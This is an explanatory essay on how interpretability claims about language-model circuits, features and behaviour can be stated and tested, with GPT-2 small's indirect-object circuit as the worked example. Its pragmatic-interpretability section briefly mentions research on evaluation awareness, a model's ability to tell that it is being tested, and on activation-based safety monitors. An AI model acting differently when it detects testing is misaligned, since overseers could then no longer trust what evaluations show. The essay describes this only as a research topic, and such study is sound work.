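# Testing interpretability claims about circuits, features and behaviour

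## What does it mean to describe a neural network at a level?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them until the network does well at some task, which for a language model is usually predicting the next piece of a text. A person with a copy of the network can read every weight and still not know why it produces one word rather than another.

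A claim about a neural network can describe a regularity in its outputs, information it represents internally, a procedure it carries out, or the parts that carry out that procedure. These are different levels of description, and a claim's level is the kind of thing it is about. The distinction matters because researchers often gather evidence at one level and draw a conclusion at another, and that step needs a separate argument.

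### Inside a transformer

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the transformer, the 2017 architecture that modern language models use. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments; one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

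The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 in all. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, separate two jobs within a head: one set of weights determines which positions the head attends to, and another determines what it writes as a result. The heads do not overwrite the vector. Each adds its output, so that if $x_i$ enters layer $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is the function of head $j$ in that layer, attention changes the vector to

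$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can change what one head contributes and leave the other terms in place. The activations of a layer or component are the numbers it produces while processing one input. They change from input to input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed.

### Four claims about one sentence

A behaviour is a regularity in a model's outputs over a stated set of inputs, and a claim about one needs to name its measure as well as the inputs. For example, an English speaker expects the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this pattern, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The right name had a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases. Its logit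 was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, because much of the rest went to tokens that were neither name. So "GPT-2 small completes the sentence with Mary" is almost always true as a statement about the choice between the two names, but much weaker as a statement about probability.

We can make at least four claims about the model and this sentence. All are slightly simplified from Wang and colleagues, who published a circuit of attention heads for this type of sentence.

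- The output: on sentences of this pattern, GPT-2 small gives a higher probability to the name that occurs once than to the name that occurs twice.
- A represented variable: once the model has processed the second "John", its activations at that position carry the information that this name has occurred before.
- A procedure: the model picks out the names so far, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one left over.
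- Named attention heads: heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (head 6 of layer 9 and so on, counting from zero) directly raise the score of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

The claim about a variable is a claim about a feature. We can treat an activation vector as a point in a high-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or subspace in that space that, according to the claim, represents one variable or concept. The variable's value is how far the point lies along the direction.

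A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as a part of the network "responsible for some behavior". *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring the parts to implement a recognisable algorithm. A bare list of attention heads can satisfy only the looser definition. The components also vary, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to recent circuits whose parts are learned features instead of heads. Any claim about such a circuit includes claims about its features.

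Neither kind of description replaces the other. Feature analysis describes activation vectors in isolation (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026) and does not explain how the model combines them across layers. In the example, knowing that the model represents "this name has occurred before" does not explain how that information leads the model to favour Mary.

### Ablation, interchange and sparse autoencoders

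A researcher who only observes activations can learn that they differ when a name repeats, but not whether the model uses the difference. To test that, researchers usually alter the activations and see what happens to the output.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input to remove its information. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the average value they normally receive, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This preserves the information that a name stands in a given position, but removes which name it is and whether it has occurred before. Two researchers who ablate the same head may therefore remove different information,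 depending on the average they choose.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of the model's activations on one input with the corresponding ones from another. Suppose the second input is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". A researcher takes the activations at the repeated name in this sentence and inserts them at the same position while the model processes the original. If those activations carry the identity of the repeated name, and later layers use it, the output should shift from "Mary" towards "John". Like ablation, an interchange can show that a component matters, but it also tests a prediction about which way the answer will move.

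Sparse autoencoders instead propose features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. After training, a person or another language model labels a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the largest case up to then, in which Templeton and colleagues learned up to 34 million features from one commercial model. One feature was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, in pictures and in text in many languages. When the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it normally would not. Davies and Khakzar add that nobody knew what share of the features could be interpreted so clearly.

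### Marr's levels and where they stop fitting

The vocabulary of levels comes from cognitive science. In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps it follows. The implementational level covers what physically carries out those steps. A cash register illustrates all three (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, it performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying, or it may use binary ones. At the implementational level, gears or silicon may carry out the steps.

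Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies Marr's levels to opaque machine-learning systems as a set of questions: what a system does and why, how it does it, and where. By "where" Zednik means physical hardware, such as the chips in a self-driving car. On that reading, an attention head does not belong to the implementational level, because it is a set of matrix operations that can run on any suitable chip.

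Three works from 2024 applied Marr's levels to the internals of trained networks, treating the network's parts as the implementation, or at least as where the algorithm can be observed. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi et al. (2024) add a fourth level to Marr's three, for the primitive operations from which a network builds its algorithms. They object that many studies locate a part with a causal effect and call it the mechanism without specifying what the part does. As a caution, they cite work on factual recall by Hase et al., who found that locating the layers that carry a fact does not guarantee that editing those layers will change it. He et al. (2024) ask that every study state the level of its main claim, and find that the computational level is the most neglected. Davies and Khakzar (2024) split Marr's middle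 level into semantic interpretation (what a model represents) and algorithmic interpretation (what operations it performs on those representations).

Behaviour, feature and circuit do not correspond, in that order, to Marr's three levels, and different papers assign them to different levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives another variant.

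| Work | Level of circuits | Level of features from sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | implementational | algorithmic |
| Davies and Khakzar | algorithmic | algorithmic (the semantic half) |
| Ku and colleagues | implementational | implementational |

This disagreement is mostly about how to apply Marr's levels, not about networks. A circuit claim that only names heads concerns implementation, and one that also assigns each head a step concerns an algorithm too. A feature claim concerns representation, which Marr put at the algorithmic level, but it also picks out a direction in the activations of a particular layer, which looks like implementation. Ku and colleagues remark that neural networks blur the line between these two levels. The word "algorithm" doesn't reliably indicate the algorithmic level either. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for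 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) assigns its "universal abstract algorithm" to Marr's computational level.

Behaviour fits the computational level badly as well. Vilas and colleagues distinguish an observed behaviour from the capacity behind it. For example, a model may separate cats and dogs from inanimate objects because it represents animals, or because the backgrounds of the photographs differ. Marr's top level also includes the reason for the behaviour. For the example sentence, we could describe the problem that GPT-2 small solves as naming the indirect object, or as predicting the next token of ordinary text. Under the second description, we would expect errors where the correct answer is an improbable string. Ku and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues found such errors in GPT-4. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when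 the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29.

Knowing whether a claim is about outputs, a variable, a procedure or components is more useful for testing it than knowing which of Marr's labels it was given.

### How one level constrains another

In 1976, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio described the levels as "nearly independent". Vilas and colleagues, like He and colleagues, put more weight on the constraints between levels, and the example sentence shows the extent of those constraints.

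At the level of output, the rule "repeat the first name in the text" gives the right answer, "Mary", for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It fails when the names change places, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model that gets both orders right is not following that rule, but at least two other rules fit its answers. One is to discard any name that occurs twice, and the other is to output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They give the same answer on every sentence of the original pattern, so testing on that pattern cannot distinguish them. That takes a sentence like "When Mary and John left Mary's flat, John gave a drink to", where discarding repeated names leaves nothing and the grammatical rule still gives "Mary".

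Zednik describes a case in which researchers examined a network's activations to settle a question of this sort. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied small recurrent networks that evaluate expressions such as (5-((2-3)+7)). A network could work out each bracket once it closes, or keep a running total and flip the signs as needed. Both strategies give -1, so the output doesn't show which one the network uses. After the symbol 3, however, the intermediate result should be -1 under the bracket strategy and 6 under the running total. The researchers trained a second network to predict these intermediate values from the activations, and its predictions fitted the running total better.

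The procedure and the components constrain each other. Discarding repeated names requires components that detect the repetition and later components that use the result, though the procedure does not specify which of the 144 heads these are. A head in layer 9 can read only what earlier layers have written. If the information that "John" is a repeat first appeared in layer 10, heads 9.6 and 9.9 could not use it, and any procedure that assigned them that job would be wrong.

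Because these constraints are loose, some claims about a model can be true while others about the same model are false. The activations may carry the information that "John" has occurred before without any later layer using it, which would make the claim about the variable true and the claim about the procedure false. Davies and Khakzar count this gap between what can be read from a representation and what the model does with it as perhaps the main weakness of methods that only read. The claim about the three named heads could also be true and the claim about the procedure false, if the heads raise the score of "Mary" for some reason other than that "John" is a repeat. Conversely, a second copy of GPT-2 small, trained from a different random start, might discard repeated names using quite different heads. The claims about output and procedure would then be true of this copy, but the claim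 about heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 would be false. Showing that a claim about heads is false therefore doesn't count against the claim about the procedure, unless that claim was that those particular heads carry out the procedure.

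## What must an interpretability claim state before it can be tested?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers, and writes "this is the refusal feature". This claim is hard to test because the researcher can reinterpret it after seeing the results. If changing the activation along this direction has no effect on the replies, they can say that the feature only carries information. If the effect appears in English but not in German, they can say that the claim was only about English. If a second direction works just as well, they can say that they didn't mean there was only one refusal feature.

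### The demand for falsifiable claims

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had sometimes led to illusory progress. They examined work on single neurons and on saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that matter most to the output. A saliency map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right, but nobody has said what the map would look like if the method did not work. Leavitt and Morcos accepted intuition as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers then turned it into claims an experiment could contradict.

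*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses of causal and mechanistic research as "weakly to moderately falsifiable". A properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects of the intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions. It must concern the network itself, not the software around it (model-level). It must refer to things the researcher takes to be real, not convenient fictions (ontic). It must trace cause to effect step by step without gaps (causal-mechanistic), and it must be falsifiable. They explain the first three conditions by contrast with other kinds of explanation, but they don't spell out what falsifiability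 requires.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that one true explanation is always available. If a network $f$ turns input $x$ into output $y$, a full trace of the computation is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. For GPT-2 small, such a trace runs to hundreds of millions of arithmetic operations per token. They add that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also makes no prediction about any other input. A useful claim has to leave out most of the trace and still hold for inputs the researcher has not yet tried, since testing those inputs can show that the claim is wrong.

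A claim can also leave out too much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, "discard any name that occurs twice" and "output the name that is not the subject" are both behaviourally faithful, but at most one describes the steps the model takes.

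### The parts of a claim

A testable version of "this is the refusal feature" might look like this. The figures are illustrative, and a real study would set its own before running the test.

- **Object:** the component along a stated direction $v$ of the activation vector after layer 15 of a named model, at the last token of the request.
- **Role:** this component carries the variable "refuse this request", and later layers use it to begin the reply.
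- **Behaviour and input range:** whether the reply is a refusal, for single requests in English from two published lists, one that the model normally refuses and one that it normally answers.
- **Permitted intervention:** on a request the model normally answers, replace the value along $v$ with its value on a request the model refuses, and leave the rest of the vector as it was.
- **Metric and threshold:** the share of normally answered requests that the model now refuses, which should rise from under 5 per cent to at least 80. Changes of the same size along random directions should leave it under 10.
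- **Level:** a represented variable. The claim does not cover which components compute the variable, or whether other directions would have the same effect.
- **Refuting result:** either threshold fails on requests that played no part in finding $v$, or harmless requests with violent vocabulary ("How do I kill a Linux process?"), which the model answers, score as high along $v$ as refused ones.

The role needs the most care, because "represents" can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The intervention above tests the last criterion, because if the claim is right, the model will treat a harmless request as one to refuse. The question about the Linux process tests whether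 $v$ stands for refusal or only for words that tend to occur in requests the model refuses.

Without a threshold, any increase would support the claim, even one from 3 per cent to 6. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that the measure of precision is also a choice. A safety guarantee needs a much stricter threshold than a rough steering tool. Stating the threshold in advance also lets readers notice if a claim that failed at one threshold later reappears at another.

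### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state such claims in the vocabulary of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Their first term is the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the claim about refusal, it is the average change in the probability of a refusal,

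$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h_v := \tilde h_v),\, x) - p(\text{refusal} \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $D$ is the population of normally answered requests, $h_v$ is the activation's value along $v$, and $\tilde h_v$ is the value taken from a refused request. The $do$ means that the researcher sets the value, as opposed to waiting for inputs on which it happens to occur. The share of refusals in a sample of, say, 500 requests is then an estimate of this quantity.

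A probe, a classifier trained to read a property off the activations, has a different estimand, which is how well refusal can be decoded from this layer. A probe can be accurate even when steering, which means adding a multiple of the same direction to the activations, does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and others that found this.

An equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. The two rules about names belong to the same class until a researcher tries a sentence like the one about Mary's flat. Joshi and colleagues compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

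An estimand is identifiable if the evidence is enough to determine its value. More precisely, it is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every explanation in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then shows which class is correct, but not which explanation within that class.

An autoencoder shows how identification can fail even when a method does its job perfectly. An encoder $r$ compresses activations $x$ into a list of numbers and a decoder $q$ rebuilds them. Training minimises the error

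$$\|x - q(r(x))\|^2.$$

For any invertible function $a$, replacing $r$ with $a \circ r$ and $q$ with $q \circ a^{-1}$ leaves the error unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. If one number in the original list responded to speech and another to music, both numbers in the new list may respond to a mixture of speech and music, and the error is no reason to prefer either list. Sparse autoencoders also penalise lists with many active features, which rules out many such mixtures. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well, and that several circuits can produce the same behaviour.

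How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the purpose. Sorting requests into two kinds may work even if the features are mixed together, as long as a straight boundary still separates the kinds. Steering requires identifying the right subspace. Joshi and colleagues think editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual features.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal.

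| Rung | Question | What the evidence licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal here. |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt. |
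| Counterfactual | On one harmful prompt that the model answered, would a different activation have led it to refuse? | In this run, the change would have caused a refusal. | The same holds for other inputs. |

An association between the activation along $v$ and refusal does not show that the activation contributes to refusal, because the two may have a common cause. For example, an earlier layer might encode that a request is about weapons, and this could affect both the activation and the refusal by separate routes. The activation would then predict refusals without contributing to them. Setting the activation directly and checking whether refusals change tests whether it contributes.

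Joshi and colleagues regard the third rung, counterfactuals, as mostly out of reach. To evaluate a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, a researcher infers the hidden circumstances of the actual case, changes one thing, and works out what follows with those circumstances held fixed. In their view, activation patching performs only the second step. This view seems too strict for a claim about one activation in one run. A network's computation is deterministic, so the same input gives the same activations, and there are no hidden circumstances to infer. A researcher can run the prompt again with that one activation changed and read off the new probabilities.

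This difficulty arises with variables described in human terms. To ask what the model would have done if it had "recognised the harm" in this request, with everything else the same, we have to know which part of the activations represents recognising harm and which part represents everything else. Any claim about that division also needs evidence. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers as an open problem.

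The ladder doesn't cover uniqueness either. If ablating a circuit changes a behaviour, the evidence is on the correct rung, the second, but it doesn't show that this is the only circuit with that effect. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap, as distinct from a rung mismatch, in which the evidence comes from too low a rung.

### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often claims are worded more strongly than their methods support. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, chosen to span the main methods but without formal stratification. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims under human oversight and assigned each a rung for its method and another for its wording. Probing counted as association, the first rung, and ablation and patching counted as intervention, the second. Wording such as "correlates with"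 went on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) had a gap, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent. In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically a patching result described as what a head "performs". In the other 23 it was two rungs, such as a probing result described as what the model "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate (64 per cent) and applied papers the lowest (35 per cent).

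The overall figure is sensitive to how the claims are classified. It falls to 47.0 per cent if the 12 claims whose gap depends only on a definite article or a conventional verb count as having no gap. Seven language models using the same codebook found gaps in between 34 per cent (DeepSeek V3) and 66 per cent (Mistral Large) of the same claims. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in 42 per cent when given a single fixed prompt. Agreement on the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

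Much depends on how "encodes" is classified. The codebook puts it on the third rung, but the checklist for authors at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, so some of the gaps are probably differences in vocabulary. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how a reader could take the wording, not whether the findings are right, and that several groups had replicated one of the papers with elevated language. The study is good evidence that such wording is common, but only weak evidence for any particular percentage.

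Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for the assumptions under which a paper's evidence would establish its causal claim. Patching, for example, assumes that the replaced activation does not switch on a normally inactive parallel pathway. A single coder recorded four things about each of ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked to cover the main methods.

- **Causal claim in the abstract:** eight papers made one implicitly and two explicitly. None named the assumptions behind it.
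- **Assumptions in the main text:** no paper had a section for them. Six discussed some, and four stated none.
- **Falsifiability:** no paper had what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis.
- **Substitution:** five papers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions. Three did so in part. The two that kept them apart were critiques of existing methods.

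The result on falsifiability is less bad than it sounds, because Lin and Liu's proposal is about tests of assumptions. A paper without such a test may still contain experiments that could have refuted its main claim.

Two further coders then classified 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu's main result is that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions. But abstracts don't have sections, so only the original ten papers provide evidence about full texts. The count for substitution is 19 of the 30 papers if the more lenient classification is used where the coders disagreed, and 26 if the harsher one is used.

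The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as support for their proposal, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. But an unclear rubric or abstracts too short to judge would produce the same disagreement.

### Is validation different from identification?

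Lin and Liu sum up their thesis as "Validation is not identification". This is logically correct, because a high score for one explanation does not rule out another with the same score. They cite Makelov and others (2024), who patched the direction that seemed to carry a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but found that activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace produced the same change. They also cite Leask and others (2025), who compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the same data, and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. This is evidence against the idea that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's one true set of features.

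The thesis is weaker as a guide to what researchers should do. Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions behind a causal estimate at the start. Economists often cannot set a wage or a price, so they need assumptions even to estimate the effect of changing it. An interpretability researcher can replace an activation directly and measure the average effect on the inputs tested without such assumptions. They become necessary only when the researcher goes on to claim that this is the mechanism.

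Experiments can also test some of what Lin and Liu call assumptions, such as the assumption that a circuit includes all the pathways that matter. A researcher can ablate the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Lin and Liu's protocol partly allows for this, since for each core assumption, authors who follow it give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it. Most of the listed assumptions then lead to further experiments. A validation score can also refute a claim, even though it cannot identify a mechanism. A claim that predicts a score of 80 per cent fails if the result is 30, whatever other mechanisms are possible.

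Ayonrinde and Jaburi put more trust in predictive success. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, that it would be a miracle for our best theories to predict so well if they were far from true. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and these respond to interventions as representations should, they think we have reason to believe the explanation is approximately right. This is a good argument against rivals that would have failed those tests, but it gives no reason to reject a rival in the same equivalence class, which would also have passed. They also concede that the significance levels in current practice may be much too weak to support their conclusion.

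When several explanations survive, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing between them by virtues such as simplicity and unification. Those virtues can be sensible reasons to work with one explanation first, but choosing this way doesn't test which one is true.

### The pragmatic objection

A researcher who wants a working tool may not care which explanation is true. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our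 Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work by the AI company Anthropic on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering worked better than complex methods.

On this view, whether $v$ is "the refusal feature" matters little if a monitor that reads $v$ catches harmful requests that other monitors miss. The objection also has merit on metrics, because a low reconstruction error is poor evidence about what a network has learned, as Joshi and colleagues agree, while a proxy task at least measures something that somebody wants.

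Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. The proxy must therefore rule out internal explanations that would do equally well on it but fail on the goal, which amounts to requiring identifiability. They cite Kantamneni and others (2025), who found that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues think this happened because the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

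The reply is convincing for situations that nobody can sample in advance, such as conditions that have not yet arisen. It is less convincing where new data are available, because a team can then test its monitor on them without identifying anything. Identifiability results also depend on assumptions. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a method can separate sentiment from topic only if the two sometimes vary independently in the data. A team has to check this assumption too, and the original problem returns if the data used for the check differ from those in deployment.

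A pragmatic claim still needs most of the parts listed above. "This monitor detects harmful requests" has to specify the monitor, the range of requests, the metric, the threshold and the result that would count as failure. It can omit $v$'s role in the model and the interventions that would test that role, because the claim is about the monitor's output. For the same reason, a monitor that works well is not by itself evidence that the model uses $v$ to decide whether to refuse.

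## How is a claim about a circuit tested, and what refutes it?

Researchers who say they have found the circuit for a behaviour may mean that certain components matter to it, that those components are enough to produce it, or that each component has a particular role in producing it. These claims need different experiments, and a circuit can pass some of them and fail others.

To show that some components matter, a researcher ablates them and measures how far the behaviour declines. If it doesn't decline, that is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because other components can compensate. To show that the components suffice, the researcher ablates everything else, and the claim fails if most of the behaviour disappears. One result doesn't imply the other. For example, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does badly at choosing between "Mary" and "John" when its first feed-forward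 network is ablated. But that network can't choose a name by itself, because it never moves information between positions.

Ablation alone can't show what role a component plays in a circuit. If ablating a head makes "Mary" less likely, the head may have copied the name, marked "John" as a repeat, or supplied something that all later heads need. A claim about the head's role has to predict something more specific, such as which word the head attends to, or which way the answer shifts when the head's activation is replaced with one from another sentence. If that prediction fails, the claim is refuted, even if the circuit as a whole passes every other test.

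### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the set of all the model's components and $C$ the circuit. For any set of components $S$, let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when the researcher ablates everything outside $S$.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Many papers report the share $F(C)/F(M)$ instead.
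- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still do about equally well when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of $C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** every component makes a difference in at least one setting. For every $v$ in $C$ there is a $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

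Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A claimed circuit consisting of only one of them is faithful but not complete, because if $K$ is that whole sub-circuit, removing it leaves no components in the claimed circuit, while the model can still do the task using the other. The two together are complete, and they are also minimal, because removing a component from one changes the score once the other has been removed.

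A single subset $K$ is enough to refute completeness, but establishing it would require testing every subset, about 67 million for a circuit of 26 heads. For minimality, one suitable $K$ is enough to show that a component belongs in the circuit, while showing that it doesn't would require searching through every $K$.

All three criteria also depend on what the researcher substitutes for the ablated activations. Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John", and each name is correct in half the sentences. Its output, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is the sum of contributions from two heads, P and Q. P contributes 7 and Q contributes 3 when "Mary" is correct, and they contribute −7 and −3 when "John" is correct. In the full model, the correct name's logit is therefore always 10 higher than the other's. Suppose someone claims that P alone is the circuit.

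Mean ablation replaces Q's contribution with its average over all sentences, which is 0. On a "Mary" sentence the circuit then gives 7 + 0 = 7, so it recovers 70 per cent of the behaviour. If the researcher instead takes Q's value from a "John" sentence, the circuit gives 7 − 3 = 4, or 40 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well P does when Q supplies no information, and the second measures how well P does when Q's contribution favours the wrong name.

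Some later metrics rescale the score to

$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the result with every component ablated. Here that is 0 under mean ablation and −10 with values from a "John" sentence, and the rescaled score is 70 per cent both times. The two agree only because this model simply adds up its heads. In a transformer, later layers respond to what earlier ones write, and rescaling won't in general remove the difference.

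### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit Wang and colleagues published in 2022 has 26 attention heads in seven classes. These heads, counted only at the positions where they act, make up 1.1 per cent of all head-position pairs. The table gives the claimed roles for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class of heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|
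| Duplicate token | at the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction | at the second "John", attend to "went", and so also record where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | at the final "to", pick up this record and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
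| Negative name mover | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the heads by using path patching to work backwards from the output. Path patching replaces what one head sends to a chosen later component with its value on a sentence about three unrelated names, and leaves the head's other paths unchanged. They then tested the heads' roles separately. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

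Wang and colleagues also tested what information the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood in a different place. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When the donor sentence had a different repeated name in the same place, the fall was under 8 per cent. So the heads mostly pass on where the name first occurred, and a claim that they pass on which name it was would have failed this test. There is less evidence for other roles. The researchers list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

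The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent. It also passed the minimality test, since removing any one head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's in some setting. It failed the completeness test. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no large gap between circuit and model, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that their circuit did not pass the hardest tests. They also tried a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads. It would have looked better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone, because its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, but removing even random subsets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

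The researchers also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. The researchers added a sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred "John" in 23.4 per cent of these cases, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the claim that repetition matters. But the rule "discard any name that occurs twice" would discard both names here, and the model still preferred "Mary" in more than three quarters of cases, so the rule can't fully describe the procedure.

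### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

How much of the 87 per cent is due to the circuit, and how much to the way of measuring it? Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, separate six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them
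- what value to put in
- at which token positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies that they compared had used seven different combinations.

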